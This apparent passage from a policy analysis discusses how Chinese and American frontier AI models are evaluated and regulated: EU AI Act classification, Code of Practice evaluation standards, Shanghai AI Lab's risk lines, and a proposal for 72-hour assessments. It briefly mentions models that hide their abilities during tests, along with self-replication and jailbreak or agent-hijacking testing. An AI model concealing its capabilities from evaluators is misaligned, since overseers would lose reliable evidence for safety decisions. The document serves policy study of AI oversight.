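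The European Commission can also classify a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and number of users. One criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

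This list fits the evidence from the Chinese cases fairly well. Time horizons and cyber ranges bear on autonomy, and ARC-type puzzles bear on adaptability. But the annex doesn't specify any benchmark, passing score or weighting, so the Commission could cite V4 Pro's mathematics scores to justify classifying it, or its result on AISI's cyber range to justify not doing so. The user counts also work poorly for open-weight models, since people who run a downloaded copy don't register with the developer.

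The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model has to match them to meet the definition. On a strict reading, a model that always trailed the leaders by four months would never do so, even if it could do everything that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview in April. The fixed compute threshold partly makes up for this, because a model can cross it while trailing the leaders. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies, so any Chinese model it designates should appear there.

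### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how developers can meet these duties. As the Network notes, the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions tested and free of errors in method. Tests with faulty marking, including much of SWE-bench Verified, lack it. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which is difficult when a benchmark is private.

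Under the Code, developers should also draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against models that hide their abilities during a test. The Code gives 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations. Most outside tests of Chinese models have not met these standards. But the standards apply to companies that sign the Code and test their own models, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

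A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice still has to obey the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model, and evaluate it directly or through independent experts. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American evaluators have no comparable power over a Chinese company. The threat of a fine works best against a company with customers or property in Europe, and it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

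### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions test American models too. GAIR's AIME scores, which Leech used as a check, covered both countries' models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and self-replication.

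The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger protections, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or released further. In mid-2025 it found no model over a red line, and none over the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. CAISI's reports emphasise which country is ahead, while the laboratory applied the same fixed thresholds to models from both countries. A weakness of this approach is that the laboratory had to decide what score counts as crossing the yellow line.

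A Chinese evaluator can reach a closed American model only through the developer's service, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China. A low score could reflect filters, restricted access or a change to the service, and the evaluator would have little way to tell which.

### A verdict within 72 hours

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed much faster official assessments. Its report *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) examines the security risks of advanced Chinese AI and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, which published a partial translation, the proposal would have the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking within 72 hours of a major release.

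The first official results on recent Chinese models took longer:

| Model | Evaluator | Time from announcement to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about a week |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, preliminary | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 34 days |

CAISI took nine days to publish its work on GLM-5.2 after finishing it, while CNAS would allow three days for the whole assessment. Meanwhile, press reports on GLM-5.2 relied on companies' tests of narrow tasks. Even a modest official statement on the third day would have given readers better information. Buyers also decide early whether to try a model, and defenders need to know whether to hurry.

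Jailbreak and hijacking tests suit a short deadline because they consist of many brief, automated trials. Exam-type benchmarks are also quick to run. Even a cyber range needn't take long, since an evaluator can do many runs at once. If a model completes the attack in one run out of ten, 29 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At AISI's estimate of $1.19 per run for V4 Pro, those runs would cost about $35.

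People's time is the scarcer resource. Someone has to check whether a host is serving the model badly, adapt the scaffold and read the transcripts. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a typical evaluation. Evaluators can do some of the work before a release by agreeing on the tests, settings and form of the report. This would save days, and the Network considers such preregistration good practice because it keeps evaluators from changing their plans after seeing the results.

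The CNAS report shows the danger of drawing conclusions from whatever scores are available. In Huxiu's translation, it cites scores of about 50 percent on SWE-bench Pro as enough to support selective use of Chinese models in intelligence analysis and planning military operations. But SWE-bench Pro tests software repair, which is a different kind of work, and less than a month after the report came out, OpenAI judged about 30 percent of the benchmark's problems to be broken. The biological evidence is closer to the claim it supports. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on text questions about virology, against a human average of 22.6 percent. That indicates useful knowledge, but it doesn't show that a user could do the laboratory work. The report also acknowledges that the most rigorous studies of biological weapons risk had left out Chinese models.

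Evaluators could keep the early deadline if they published in stages and stated their confidence each time:

| Time after release | Reasonable to report | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Jailbreak and hijacking rates, abilities the model has already shown | Lag, and whether the model lacks any ability |
| 2 to 4 weeks | Comparison with named models, with intervals and settings | Reliability on long tasks |
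| 3 months | Several cyber ranges, adapted scaffolds, reviewed transcripts | What further training could add |

The main objection is that people may remember only the first report. Headlines can easily turn an early "no evidence of dangerous ability" into "safe", and a later correction may look like political pressure. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving such verdicts out of the first report, because three days is too short to support them. The three days should start when outsiders can first use the model. GLM-5.3's developer held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model, and evaluators with access during that time could have reported before anyone could download it.

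### How much evidence, and whose burden

Neither the American guidance nor the EU rules state how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. No single number would suit every decision. If acting unnecessarily does harm *C*, and failing to act when the model has the ability does harm *L*, acting is worthwhile once the probability that the model has the ability exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). When a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that probability is 10 percent, which may be enough to justify urgent software repairs. When the two errors are equally harmful, it is 50 percent. One success in ten runs could therefore justify warning defenders but not a ban. Officials would have to estimate both harms, and they will often disagree about them.

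The burden of proof is just as unsettled, except in one part of EU law. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but has to substantiate the claim. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case that a model poses systemic risk. The Act doesn't specify what the Commission should conclude about a model's abilities if the developer refuses access to it.

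One option is to presume that an untested model is dangerous. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, and it is easiest to defend for closed models, because only the developer can let others inspect them. It makes less sense for open-weight models, which evaluators can test without permission. The information evaluators lack about those models is mainly about training data, and it has more to do with contamination than with danger. The presumption would also have to apply to American models. If the US government presumed that models were dangerous because their Chinese developers refused to help CAISI, the Chinese government could presume the same about models from American companies that don't let Chinese institutions test them.
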